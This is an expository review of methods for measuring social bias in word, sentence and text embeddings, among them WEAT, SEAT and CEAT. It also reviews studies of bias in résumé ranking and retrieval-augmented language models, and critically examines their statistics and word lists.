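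Greenwald and colleagues reported the difference in speed as an effect size called Cohen's $d$. They took the logarithm of each reaction time, subtracted the mean for one pairing from the mean for the other, and divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The test on flowers and insects had 32 participants and gave an effect size of 1.35.

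An embedding has no reaction times, so Caliskan and colleagues used cosine similarity instead, treating a high cosine between two words as analogous to a fast response. They kept the rest of the design, with two sets of target words (such as flowers and insects) and two sets of attribute words (such as pleasant and unpleasant). Using sets reduces the noise from words with several meanings, such as "rose" and "fly", because each is only one of 25 words in its set.

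### Calculating the score

The association of a target word $w$ is its average cosine with the attribute words in $A$ minus its average cosine with those in $B$:

$$s(w,A,B)=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

This is closely related to the gender projection of 2016. If $A$ contains only "she", $B$ contains only "he" and all vectors have length one, $s$ is the dot product of $w$ with she − he. *Semantic Properties of Cosine Based Bias Scores for Word Embeddings* (Schröder, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) shows that, for larger sets, $s$ is the dot product of $w$ with the difference between the average vectors of $A$ and $B$.

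The test statistic compares two target sets $X$ and $Y$ of $n$ words each. If $\bar s_X$ and $\bar s_Y$ are the average associations of the words in the two sets, the statistic is $n$ times the difference between them:

$$S(X,Y,A,B)=n\,(\bar s_X-\bar s_Y)$$

The effect size divides the difference between the two means by the standard deviation of all the target words' associations:

$$d=\frac{\bar s_X-\bar s_Y}{\operatorname{SD}_{X\cup Y}}$$

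To judge whether the result could be chance, Caliskan and colleagues used a permutation test. Put all the target words in one pool, divide the pool into two equal sets $X_i$ and $Y_i$ in every possible way, and compute the statistic for each split. The p-value is the share of splits that do at least as well as the real one:

$$p=\Pr_i\big[S(X_i,Y_i,A,B)\ge S(X,Y,A,B)\big]$$

Suppose $A$ contains male words and $B$ female words. Two technical jobs have associations of 0.10 and 0.06, and two other jobs have −0.12 and −0.04. The means are 0.08 and −0.08, so they differ by 0.16. The population standard deviation of the four values is 0.086, so the effect size is 0.16/0.086, or about 1.9. Schröder and colleagues prove that the effect size cannot exceed 2 when it is computed with the population standard deviation, so 1.9 is almost the maximum.

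However, there are only six ways to divide four words into two pairs. The real split has the largest statistic of the six, 0.32, which gives a p-value of 1/6, or 0.17. No result from four words could fall below the usual threshold of 0.05. With eight words in each set, the smallest size that Caliskan and colleagues used for most of their tests of gender and age, there are 12,870 splits, and this limit no longer matters. (Their printed formula has ">" where their description has "or greater". Taken literally, the formula would give the four words a p-value of zero.)

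With 25 words in each set, there are about 126 trillion splits, too many to try. According to the supplement to *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (2019), Caliskan and colleagues drew 100,000 random splits, fitted a normal curve to the results, and calculated the p-value from the curve. For the four jobs, a normal curve would give a p-value of about 0.05, but an exact count gives 0.17. Their p-value for flowers and insects is below one in ten million. Counting 100,000 splits cannot establish a probability that small, so the figure depends on the curve being accurate far into its tail. The conclusion that flowers and insects differ hardly depends on this, but the p-value's exponent shouldn't be treated as precise.

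The effect size has a different weakness. It measures how much the two sets differ compared with the variation among the words, so it can be near 2 even when the associations are small. If all four associations were divided by ten, to 0.010, 0.006, −0.012 and −0.004, the difference between the means would shrink to 0.016, but the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor, and the effect size would still be 1.9. If the technical jobs both had an association of 0.01 and the others both had −0.01, the effect size would be exactly 2, higher than in the original example, even though the associations are much weaker.

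Schröder and colleagues found the same problem in DistilBERT, a small version of BERT. They tested a longer and a shorter list of stereotypically male and female job titles. The shorter list separated the two groups more clearly but had a lower effect size. They conclude that WEAT is useful for confirming that a bias exists but not for measuring its strength. The undivided associations are not an easy substitute, because their largest possible value depends on how far apart the attribute words are in a given model. A difference of 0.05 may therefore be large in one model and small in another.

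### The results beside the human ones

Caliskan and colleagues applied the test to a GloVe embedding that its makers had trained on 840 billion tokens of web text. They chose IATs that concerned general attitudes in society and that used words, since an embedding of words cannot process the photographs in other versions. As a check, they repeated everything with the word2vec embedding of Google News. These are the effect sizes:

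| Target words | Attribute words | People (IAT) | GloVe | word2vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | pleasant, unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 | 1.54 |
| Musical instruments, weapons | pleasant, unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 | 1.63 |
| European American, African American names | pleasant, unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 | 0.58 |
| Male, female names | career, family | 0.72 | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Maths, arts | male, female | 0.82 | 1.06 | 0.97 |
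| Science, arts | male, female | 1.47 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Mental, physical disease | temporary, permanent | 1.01 | 1.38 | 1.30 |
| Young, old people's names | pleasant, unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 | −0.08 |

Every association tested in the GloVe embedding runs in the same direction as the human one and is statistically significant, although GloVe learned only from which words appear together, not from reaction times. The comparison of flowers and insects checks the method, because the human association is widely shared and uncontroversial. The race and gender results are harder to dismiss because the same procedure also finds the expected association between flowers and pleasantness.

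Caliskan and colleagues warn that the sizes of the human and embedding effects are not comparable, because the "subjects" in WEAT are words. The standard deviation in an IAT reflects differences among people or among their responses, while in WEAT it reflects differences among words, such as names or flowers. An embedding combines the writing of millions of people into one set of vectors, so it contains no record of how those people differ. In the table, the career and family test has the smallest effect in people and the largest in GloVe, so the embedding reproduces the direction of the human biases but not their order of strength.

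The word2vec results are less uniform. The difference between young and old people's names disappeared, and the effect for names by race fell from 1.41 to 0.58. Caliskan and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the smaller collection of text, about 100 billion tokens, in which many names are rare and have noisy vectors. This is plausible for the age test, which has only eight names in each set. But news articles and web pages also differ in content, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the size of the collection or its content explains the weaker results.

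They also tested the names from a well-known hiring experiment. Bertrand and Mullainathan had sent nearly 5,000 résumés to 1,300 job advertisements, changing only the applicant's name, and candidates with European American names were 50% more likely to get an interview. In GloVe, the European American names were also closer to pleasant words, with an effect size of 1.50. An earlier draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), treated closeness to pleasant words as a stand-in for an invitation to interview. The published paper more cautiously presents the result as additional evidence that implicit bias helps to explain the employers' decisions. This evidence is still indirect, because the employers may have reacted to something other than pleasantness, such as a guess about the applicant's social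 class.

### Women's share of occupations

The human results concern attitudes, but some associations could simply reflect facts. To investigate this, Caliskan and colleagues developed a companion method, the Word Embedding Factual Association Test (WEFAT). It has a single set of target words, each with a known quantity attached, such as the percentage of women in an occupation. For each word, it computes

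$$s(w,A,B)=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)}{\operatorname{SD}_{x\in A\cup B}\cos(w,x)}$$

and then uses linear regression to test whether these scores predict the quantity. The division here uses the variation among the attribute words, so each occupation gets its own score.

Caliskan and colleagues took 2015 employment figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The embedding has vectors for single words, so they shortened job titles of several words (for example, "chemical engineer" became "engineer") and dropped those they could not shorten. For the remaining 50 occupations, the scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of workers who were women. For 50 first names that both men and women use, the scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the percentage of women among people with that name in the 1990 census.

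The correlation of 0.90 is much higher than the 0.51 that Bolukbasi and colleagues found with crowd workers' ratings of stereotypes, although the two studies used different occupations, embeddings and formulas. The higher figure suggests that much of the gender association of occupation words comes from who does the work. If distances should match women's share of each job, this embedding does rather well, at least in how it orders occupations. The correlation does not measure whether the embedding exaggerates the differences, since doubling every gap between male and female occupations would leave the correlation at 0.90.

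An accurate association can still produce a bad result when a system applies it to an individual. Caliskan and colleagues entered two Turkish sentences into Google Translate, one about a doctor and one about a nurse, both with the genderless pronoun "o". The program returned "He is a doctor. She is a nurse." They got the same pattern from Finnish, Estonian, Hungarian and Persian. However accurate the employment statistics are, the translation added a claim about each person's gender that was not in the Turkish.

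### Measuring the past and other countries

Caliskan and colleagues suggested that WEAT might measure the associations of historical populations, who cannot take an IAT, from what they wrote. In *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes* (2018), Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues applied a similar measure to embeddings of text from different decades. They found that the gender bias of occupation words followed the percentage of women in those occupations over time. Their formula differed from WEAT's, but according to *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings and Its Impact on Bias Metrics* (2022), the various formulas in this field tend to give similar results.

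The match with employment figures supports the method by showing that the vectors reflect real conditions in each period. It is weaker evidence about attitudes, since accurate reporting on who held which job would produce the same trend.

*Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language are stronger in more economically developed and individualistic countries* (Napp, 2023) used WEAT to compare countries instead of periods. Napp took existing embeddings of Wikipedia in 82 languages and of web pages in 75, translated the IAT's word lists, and measured how strongly each embedding associated men with careers, maths and science and women with family and the arts. She then matched each language to the country that contributes most to its Wikipedia. Across 63 countries, the combined score correlated at 0.67 with an index of individualism and at 0.54 with national income. In the web text, the career–family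 score was 0.042 for the language matched to the United States and −0.003 for the one matched to Bangladesh. These scores are differences between cosines, not divided by the standard deviation.

The finding is surprising because wealthier countries are also more equal in many respects, so they might be expected to have weaker stereotypes. Napp suggests that people in individualistic societies see differences between men's and women's lives as free choices that reveal their natures, whereas people elsewhere attribute them to social rules. She also acknowledges that the text may only reflect larger differences in what men and women do.

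Several things could produce the correlation without any difference in stereotypes. Text in one language can come from many countries, and much of the English on the web comes from outside the United States. The lists were originally American, and their translations may work less well in some languages. Poorer countries tend to produce less text online, and vectors from small collections are noisy, which could hide a real association. Napp got similar results when she kept only the largest Wikipedias and when she controlled for continent and language family. These checks make an accident of sampling less likely, but they do not test whether the lists mean the same thing everywhere. The scores from Wikipedia and from web pages also correlated only moderately, at 0.59 for the combined score and 0.42 for science and arts.

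### Sensitivity to the word lists

A WEAT result depends on which words the tester picks to stand for a concept. Caliskan and colleagues used psychologists' lists to avoid picking words that would give a striking result. They did drop some African American names that were too rare in the embedding's text, along with an equal number of European American names chosen at random. But the psychologists had chosen the words to test people, and some of the words have connections in text that complicate the result. The science list includes "Einstein" and "NASA", and "Einstein" may be close to male words because Einstein was a man. The unpleasant list includes "jail" and "poverty". If reporters mention Black Americans in articles about imprisonment or poverty, their names will move towards those words, even if the articles are sympathetic.

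Caliskan and colleagues' results show how much the choice of attribute words can matter. They tested the names from the résumé experiment with the original attribute list and with a shorter one that included words such as "joy", "agony" and "awful" but not "jail" or "poverty". With the shorter list, the effect size fell from 1.50 to 1.28 in GloVe and from 1.24 to 0.72 in word2vec. The names and vectors were the same in each comparison, so only the attribute words could have caused the drop. This fits the idea that words about social conditions inflate the score, but the lists differ in many other ways, and the shorter one still gave a significant result both times.

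Napp also tried alternative word lists. Across the Wikipedia embeddings, the new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.80 for career and family and 0.74 for science and arts. The average score barely changed. The relation between individualism and the career–family score remained but fell from 0.56 to 0.35, so the direction of her finding is better supported than its size.

One remedy is to use longer lists that someone else compiled for another purpose. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) took words for emotions from LIWC, a dictionary that sorts words into psychological categories. European American names again came out as more pleasant than African American names. Men's and women's names showed no clear difference in emotion, so using the longer lists does not reveal bias in every comparison.

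*What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) describes a program that generates association tests from the embedding and a list of first names. Crowd workers confirmed that the associations it found were largely consistent with human stereotypes about race, gender, religion and age. The program can uncover biases that the researcher would not have thought of. For instance, an American expert might never test for caste prejudice and so might overlook a bias against certain Indian surnames.

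*Enhancing Bias Assessment for Complex Term Groups in Language Embedding Models* (Gray, Milanova and Wu, 2024) keeps the target words but chooses the attributes at random. For each of the ten tests in the 2017 paper, its method, SD-WEAT, pools the two attribute lists and draws two sets of two words from the pool. One draw might put "male" and "female" in the first set and "woman" and "boy" in the second. SD-WEAT does this 100 times and takes the standard deviation of the 100 effect sizes as the score. If the target sets differ in gender, for example, the effect sizes will vary widely. Across the ten tests, the scores correlated at 0.79 with WEAT's.

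This makes the result less dependent on any one word and removes the need to divide the attributes into two opposing groups, which is hard for a trait such as age. But somebody still chose the list that the pool comes from. A standard deviation also has no sign, so researchers must look at the individual draws to find out which group the embedding favours.

### Sensitivity to word frequency

An embedding's vectors also partly reflect how common each word is. Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics Based on Word Embeddings*, tested whether this affects the association formula $s(w,A,B)$. They scored the whole vocabulary using the eight female and eight male words from the 2017 paper, such as "she", "daughter", "he" and "son". In a pretrained GloVe embedding, the most frequent words (about 3,000) leaned male on average,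 and rarer words leaned female. In word2vec, the hundred most frequent words leaned strongly male.

Frequent words might really appear in more masculine contexts. To rule this out, Valentini and colleagues randomly shuffled all the words in the English Wikipedia, about 1.7 billion tokens. Shuffling preserves how often each word occurs but removes any connection with its neighbours, so "nurse" appears near "she" only by chance. They made five shuffled versions, trained new embeddings on each and averaged the scores. With both GloVe and word2vec, more frequent words still leaned more male, even though the text no longer contained any information about men and women except how often they were mentioned.

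Valentini and colleagues suggest that the measure picks up the difference in frequency between the male and female words. In their Wikipedia text, "he" occurs 11.8 million times and "she" 3.5 million. If vectors of frequent words resemble each other, any frequent word will be closer to "he" than to "she". The gap comes mainly from the pronouns, while "girl" and "female" are a little more common than "boy" and "male". Choosing attribute words of similar frequency might therefore reduce the problem, although they did not test this.

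The full WEAT is partly protected from frequency effects, unlike the scores of individual words. If frequency shifts every target word's score by the same amount, the shift cancels when the test subtracts one set's scores from the other's. This requires the two sets to be equally common, and many of the African American names in the original test were so rare that Caliskan and colleagues had to drop them.

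Word frequency can badly distort the test's results, as a 2022 comparison of American metropolitan areas showed. The researchers used social media posts from each area to measure how much closer Black names were to unpleasant words than white names were. Areas with higher scores also had more racial hostility by several other measures. The frequency of Black names relative to white ones explained all of these correlations, which had looked like strong support for the test. Embeddings tend to place rare words near negative words, so the test gave higher scores where few Black people lived and their names seldom came up.

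Word frequency could also affect historical comparisons. A 2012 study by Twenge and colleagues, cited by Valentini and colleagues, found that the use of male and female pronouns in American books changed with women's status over the twentieth century. A change in an occupation's gender score might therefore partly reflect how often authors wrote "she", which a word count can measure, rather than what they wrote about women.

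As an alternative, Valentini and colleagues recommend a measure that uses the counts directly:

$$\text{Bias}_{\text{PMI}}(x)=\log\frac{P(x\mid A)}{P(x\mid B)}$$

Here $P(x\mid A)$ is the probability of finding the word $x$ near a word from $A$. If "nurse" is twice as likely to appear near female words as near male words, its score is $\log 2$, which is much easier to interpret than a difference between cosines. The scores showed no clear dependence on frequency in either the real or the shuffled text, though they leaned slightly male throughout. The measure is noisy for rare words, and it captures only first-order co-occurrence, so phrases such as "male nurse" would make nursing look masculine. Adding more gender words, such as pronouns, reduces this problem but does not eliminate it.

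### Overstated and overlooked bias

In *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) prove that WEAT's formula systematically overestimates bias. The smallest possible test illustrates how a tiny difference can produce a large effect size. If each target set contains one word, with associations $p$ and $q$, their difference is $p-q$ and their population standard deviation is half of $|p-q|$. Unless the associations are equal, the effect size is therefore always 2 or −2, whether they differ by 0.5 or by 0.0001. With larger sets the effect size can take other values, but it still compares the difference only with the spread of the chosen words' associations.

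Ethayarajh and colleagues propose replacing WEAT with the relational inner product association (RIPA). RIPA takes the dot product of a word's vector with a direction, such as the gender direction, without dividing by the vector's length or by the spread of scores across a set of words. This lets them compare a word's association in the vectors with its association in the training text. On average, word2vec did not make most words more gendered than they were in the text, but it amplified the gender association of stereotyped words, which matter most. Their proof that WEAT exaggerates bias therefore does not imply that the bias is an illusion.

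WEAT can also miss bias. Suppose each of two target sets has one job with an association of 0.10 and one with −0.10. All four jobs lean towards a gender, but the averages are equal, so the effect size is zero. If all four had an association of 0.10, the standard deviation would be zero and the effect size undefined. Schröder and colleagues explain that WEAT detects only the pattern it tests for, in which $X$ is associated with $A$ and $Y$ with $B$. A significant result can confirm that pattern, but a null result does not show that an embedding is free of bias.

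These weaknesses matter more for some uses of WEAT than for others. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) recounts that researchers first used WEAT to show that an embedding reproduces the associations found in IATs, and only later to predict bias. For the original purpose, a large effect in the expected direction is enough. Ranking embeddings by bias requires a score that rises and falls with the bias, and WEAT's effect size does not reliably do this. Later researchers also tested sentence embeddings by placing the test words in sentences, using the same effect size measure.

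### Breaking the score into parts

Some repairs keep WEAT but report more about each result. r-universe's *Tools and replication materials for Caliskan, Bryson, and Narayanan (2017)* (2024), a software package, adds confidence intervals by bootstrapping, which repeatedly draws a new sample from the existing data and recalculates the result. A wide interval may mean that a few words are responsible for the score. Bootstrapping cannot correct for a word list that misrepresents the concept.

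A 2024 multilevel version of the test addresses the loss of information when WEAT reduces four sets of words to one number. It begins with the usual effect size, then measures each target set separately against the two attributes, and then reports how close each target set is to each attribute set. If 0.10 is added to every association in the worked example, the technical jobs have associations of 0.20 and 0.16, and the other two jobs have −0.02 and 0.06. WEAT's effect size is still 1.9, because adding a constant changes neither the difference between the means nor the standard deviation. But the second pair of jobs, which leaned female before, now leans slightly male on average. The separate measurements would show this shift. They don't solve the problems of frequency or word choice, since they use the same cosines and word lists.

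Napp also looked at female and male words separately when she compared countries. In the more individualistic countries, female words were closer to family and further from careers, while male words showed no significant change. The stronger stereotype in those countries therefore comes mainly from how people write about women.

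## Bias in sentence embeddings and in the systems that use them

WEAT compares single words, but search engines and chatbots compare sentences and passages. Extending the test to sentences is difficult because a sentence also contains words that are not being tested, and models such as BERT give the same word a different vector in each sentence. A bias score matters to users only if it predicts how a system will behave, and researchers disagree about how often it does.

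### Putting the words into bland sentences

May, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, inserted the words from the original tests into templates, producing sentences such as "This is Katie", "Jamel is here" and "There is love". They chose templates with little meaning of their own, so that differences between the vectors would come from the inserted words. Their Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) applies WEAT's formulas to the sentence vectors. They tested seven models, with these effect sizes for five of them:

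| Test | Input | Average of GloVe vectors | InferSent | ELMo | GPT | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects: pleasantness | word | 1.50 | 1.56 | −0.03 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| | sentence | 1.56 | 1.65 | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| European, African American names: pleasantness | word | 1.41 | 1.33 | −0.40 | 0.60 | −0.11 |
| | sentence | 0.52 | 1.07 | −0.38 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Male, female names: career, family | word | 1.81 | 1.78 | −0.45 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
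| | sentence | 1.74 | 1.69 | −0.38 | 0.35 | 0.08 |

ELMo, GPT and BERT, the newest models, look much less biased than the others, but they also show little or no association between flowers and pleasantness when the input is a single word. If the test misses such an uncontroversial association in BERT, its failure to find a racial one is weak evidence that BERT has none. May and colleagues warn that SEAT, like WEAT, cannot show that a model is free of bias.

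Some results were also inconsistent. The test that links maths and arts with gender should give similar results to the one for science and arts. For the average of GloVe vectors, the sentence versions of both tests had p-values of about 0.00001. For BERT, the p-values were 0.00001 and 0.14, and for GPT they were 0.89 and 0.0001. A small change in the word list could therefore decide whether a model appeared biased.

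May and colleagues offer two explanations. First, the templates may not be as bland as they look, because "This is Katie" and "Katie is a person" appear in different contexts and with different frequencies in a model's training data. Second, cosine similarity may be a poor measure of closeness for these models. The second explanation fits the table, since ELMo, GPT and BERT were not trained to place similar sentences close together, whereas InferSent was trained on labelled pairs of sentences.

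The sentence tests also produced more significant results than the word tests, even though their effect sizes tended to be smaller. Each name appears in several templates, which enlarges the sample. The permutation test treats nearly identical sentences, such as "This is Adam" and "Adam is there", as separate pieces of evidence, so its p-values are probably too small.

Sentences can test for biases that single words cannot express. Psychologists have found that people judge women who clearly succeed in a typically male job to be less likeable than equally successful men. May and colleagues tested for this bias with sentences such as "Katie is an engineer with superior technical skills". They found no significant result with these sentences after correcting for the large number of tests. The only significant results in this group of tests came from bland sentences that mentioned no job, and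 these linked women's names with incompetence.

### Sampling many contexts

In *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019), Tan and Celis kept the templates but tested the vector of the word itself instead of the vector of the whole sentence. This still measures each word in only a few artificial contexts. In *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases* (2020), Guo and Caliskan replaced the templates with sentences people had written, taken from 500 million comments posted on Reddit in 2014.

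If 20 test words each appeared in just two contexts, there would be $2^{20}$, or about a million, ways to choose one vector per word, and each choice could give a different effect size. Guo and Caliskan's Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT) therefore draws one context at random for every word, computes WEAT's effect size $d_i$, and repeats this 10,000 times. It then combines the results in a weighted average:

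$$\text{combined effect size}=\frac{\sum_i v_i\,d_i}{\sum_i v_i}$$

The weight $v_i$ is larger for draws with less statistical uncertainty. The spread of the 10,000 values shows how much the association depends on context.

By this measure, ELMo was the most biased of four models, followed by BERT, GPT and GPT-2. Results sometimes differed sharply between models. In a test that compared Mexican American women with European American men, using traits that people attribute specifically to the women, ELMo had a combined effect size of 1.51 and GPT-2 had −0.32. Guo and Caliskan report that the combined effect was statistically significant in every test. This is a weak result, because all the draws use the same few words and researchers can make as many as they like. With 10,000 draws, even a tiny average effect is likely to be significant. The size and direction of the effects are more informative.

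Part of the disagreement between studies came from errors in their software. *Mind Your Bias* (2022) compared four methods derived from WEAT and found that conflicting results in the literature became more alike once these errors were corrected.

### Whether bias scores predict behaviour

WEAT, SEAT and CEAT are intrinsic measures, which use only the vectors. Extrinsic measures use a system's results, for example by comparing its error rates for men and women. The terms describe where the bias is, not how openly a system expresses it. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) explains that a subtle slight in a chatbot's answer is implicit but still extrinsic.

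In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues tested whether a lower intrinsic bias score makes systems fairer, as much work on debiasing had assumed. They used static word embeddings, which take little enough compute to train hundreds of times, and built two kinds of system on them. One performs coreference resolution, working out whom a word such as "he" refers to. The other detects hate speech in English or Spanish tweets.

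To test whether the two kinds of score correlate, the researchers made embeddings more or less biased in two ways. Before training, they removed up to 5% of the text, either sentences that supported a stereotype or sentences that contradicted it. After training, they used an algorithm that moves chosen pairs of words, such as "she" and "housekeeper", closer together or further apart. For each version, they computed WEAT's effect size, trained the system and measured the gap between groups in precision (the share of the system's positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of true cases that it finds).

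The relationship was clearest in coreference resolution, where WEAT correlated moderately with both gaps when the system used word2vec. The correlation was not significant with fastText, which is similar but also builds vectors from parts of words. English hate speech showed no overall relationship. The correlation with recall was positive when the researchers had altered the vectors and negative when they had altered the text. For gender bias in Spanish, no condition gave a positive correlation. With unmodified fastText embeddings, precision was ten points higher on hate speech against men than on hate speech against women, but with unmodified word2vec embeddings trained on the same tweets, it was four points lower.

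Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, object that the two kinds of score often measured different biases. For instance, one of the WEAT tests concerned maths and the arts, while the coreference test concerned occupations such as physician and secretary. They repeated the experiment with words matched to each task. For coreference, they used the job titles in the test sentences. For hate speech, they used words unusually common in hateful tweets or in tweets associated with one group. The correlations were now moderate to high for coreference but still weak or absent for hate speech.

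Katô and Miyao therefore explain part of the original failure. The remaining difference between the tasks is understandable. A system that must decide whether "he" is the physician or the secretary can use the association between "he" and "physician" almost directly. A hate speech detector combines many words and also learns from the human labels on its training tweets, and those labels may be biased too.

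Matching the data also matters for models that compute vectors from context. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined an intrinsic measure that had correlated strongly with extrinsic ones when both used the same dataset. When the intrinsic measure used a different dataset, it explained only 2.5% of the variation in the extrinsic one. Intrinsic scores therefore have limited practical value, because they predict behaviour best when their words come from the task's own data, and anyone who has that data can usually test the system itself.

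Evidence from large language models is also mixed. According to *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025), some studies found weak correlations between intrinsic bias scores and biased behaviour after training the model further for a task, while others found stronger ones when researchers only gave it instructions. This makes sense, because further training changes the model between the two measurements. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) used the same kind of measure before and after instructing the model and found that bias can carry over. But *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) warns that an intrinsic score can change while the model's behaviour stays the same.

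In embedding search, a bias in the cosines directly changes the order of the results, whereas a hate speech detector has a trained network between the vectors and the decision. WEAT compares words with other words, so it doesn't measure the cosines between a query and passages that search relies on.

### Current text embedding models

Chuthamsatid, Potka and Thomo, in *Word Embedding Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five text embedding models of the kind that companies use for search. They took 100,000 frequent English words and scored each one with the version of WEAT for single target words. The table shows how many words leaned each way, where "strongly" means an effect size of at least 0.8:

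| Model | Leaning female | Strongly female | Strongly male | Leaning white rather than Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 63% | 20,174 | 6,629 | 81% |
| BGE-M3 | 54% | 15,825 | 8,998 | 96% |
| Cohere embed-english-v3.0 | 33% | 8,604 | 23,695 | 85% |
| Google text-embedding-004 | 29% | 9,275 | 34,546 | 82% |
| Microsoft E5-large-v2 | 14% | 2,895 | 26,358 | 91% |

(The female share for BGE-M3 comes from the paper's table of word counts. Its text instead gives 54% as the male share.)

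Chuthamsatid and colleagues interpret a lopsided split as bias, but geometry alone could produce one. A word's score is positive if its vector points more towards the female average than the male one. In many embeddings, all the vectors share a large common component, so they point in roughly the same direction. If this component aligns slightly more with the male average than the female one, it shifts every word's score towards "male" by the same small amount. This can give most of the vocabulary a "male" score, including words that have nothing to do with gender. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) proposes whitening the vectors, which spreads them evenly in all directions, before running an association test.

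Comparing groups of words within one model avoids much of this problem. Microsoft's model put 10% of 622 words related to large technology companies on the female side, compared with 14% of the whole vocabulary. The gap is wider in Google's model (19% against 29%) and Cohere's (19% against 33%). In OpenAI's model, technology words lean slightly more female than the vocabulary as a whole. So three of the five models associate technology with men, but less strongly than they appear to from the raw counts.

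The words most clearly associated with one gender are firmer evidence of stereotypes. Chuthamsatid and colleagues grouped these words by similarity and had GPT-3.5 name the groups. Common themes were health care, beauty, fashion, home decoration and sexual content among the words associated with women, and technology, sport and business among those associated with men.

The results on race are harder to interpret because of the word lists, which ChatGPT wrote. The "white" list includes "American", "British" and "Canadian", and the "Black" list includes "Congolese", "Haitian" and "Jamaican". An ordinary English word may be closer to "American" than to "Congolese" because so much English text is about the United States. The percentages in the last column therefore mix race with nationality and with how common the list words are. The study did not test any application, so it does not show how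 these associations affect search results.

### Ranking résumés

In résumé screening, one such application, an employer can rank résumés by the cosine similarity between their embeddings and that of a job description. To test this for bias, a researcher changes only the name on a résumé, as in the earlier experiment with real employers, and checks whether its rank changes. Wilson and Caliskan did this in 2024 with embedding models built from large language models. Résumés with names common among white Americans ranked higher far more often than those with names common among Black Americans. Unlike a WEAT score, such a ranking directly affects which applicants an employer sees.

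*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) gave résumés to thirteen language models and compared how often each answered "yes" to male and female candidates who were otherwise matched. GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model, was the only one that significantly favoured men, by 1.9 percentage points, and the only one that favoured white candidates. Claude 3 Haiku favoured women by 5.8 points. The paper suggests that training models to behave well has shifted their answers in favour of women and minority candidates.

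*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared résumés that had a man's or a woman's name with a copy that had no name. It reports that one Gemini model rated an underqualified candidate lower with either a man's or a woman's name than with none. A test that compared only men's names with women's could have missed this effect.

If an employer uses embeddings to shortlist candidates and a language model to assess them, opposite biases in the two systems would not necessarily cancel, because the language model cannot favour a candidate who is not on the shortlist.

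### Retrieval can raise or lower bias

Systems that retrieve documents for a language model have at least three possible sources of bias: the documents, the embedding model that selects them and the language model that writes the answer. Two studies reached opposite conclusions about the combined effect, mainly because they used very different documents.

Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases*, built their collection from datasets about bias. These contain pairs of sentences such as "women don't know how to drive" and the same claim about men. The researchers retrieved ten sentences for each question and gave them to one of 16 language models. In one question, a man and a woman are late for a meeting, and the model must say which of them was the secretary. Since the question doesn't reveal this, the right answer is "unknown".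 The bias score is

$$\text{bias}=100\times\frac{n_s-n_c}{n}$$

where $n_s$ counts stereotyped answers, $n_c$ counts answers that go against the stereotype, and $n$ is the number of questions. These are some of the scores for gender:

| Model | No retrieval | Stereotyped sentences | Both kinds | Anti-stereotyped sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 5.16 | 14.53 | 11.31 | 4.51 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 5.65 | 14.68 | 6.80 | 0.74 |
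| Qwen 72B Instruct | −0.45 | 12.21 | 5.80 | 0.79 |
| o4-mini | 2.12 | 9.67 | 7.24 | 4.81 |

Stereotyped sentences raised every model's score. Anti-stereotyped sentences lowered the scores of most models, but not o4-mini or Qwen 72B Instruct, contrary to the paper's claim that they lowered every score. The effects were much smaller when the question contained enough information to answer it.

Parihar and Cheng (2026), in *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems*, used ordinary text instead. They split Wikipedia articles and web pages into 250-word passages and retrieved five at a time, mainly for Llama 3 8B Instruct. Their tests measure whether the model prefers a stereotyped word to an alternative, for instance "women" to "men" in a sentence about rescuing people in distress. The overall bias score fell from 2.72 without retrieval to 2.33 with Wikipedia and 2.31 with web pages. The score fell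 in nine of ten categories and rose for socio-economic status.

These findings are compatible, because a model given ten stereotypes about the subject of the question tends to follow them, while general text usually contains something else. Parihar and Cheng's result is a better guide to typical use, since their documents are more like those in a real system. Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala's result applies better when the collection is prejudiced, as a company's old personnel files might be. Parihar and Cheng attribute the fall in bias to the diversity of the retrieved text, but long passages might also weaken a preference by distracting the model, which could be tested with randomly chosen passages. They also ran each experiment only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

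The benefit of retrieval disappeared when Parihar and Cheng asked the model to reason step by step. Without retrieval, reasoning hardly changed the overall bias score (2.77 instead of 2.72). With retrieval, the score rose to 3.41 for Wikipedia and 3.53 for web pages, so a model that reasoned was more biased with retrieval than without it. This contradicts Parihar and Cheng's claim that the benefits of retrieval persist under reasoning, which they make because some correlations between bias and the tone of the answers became weaker.

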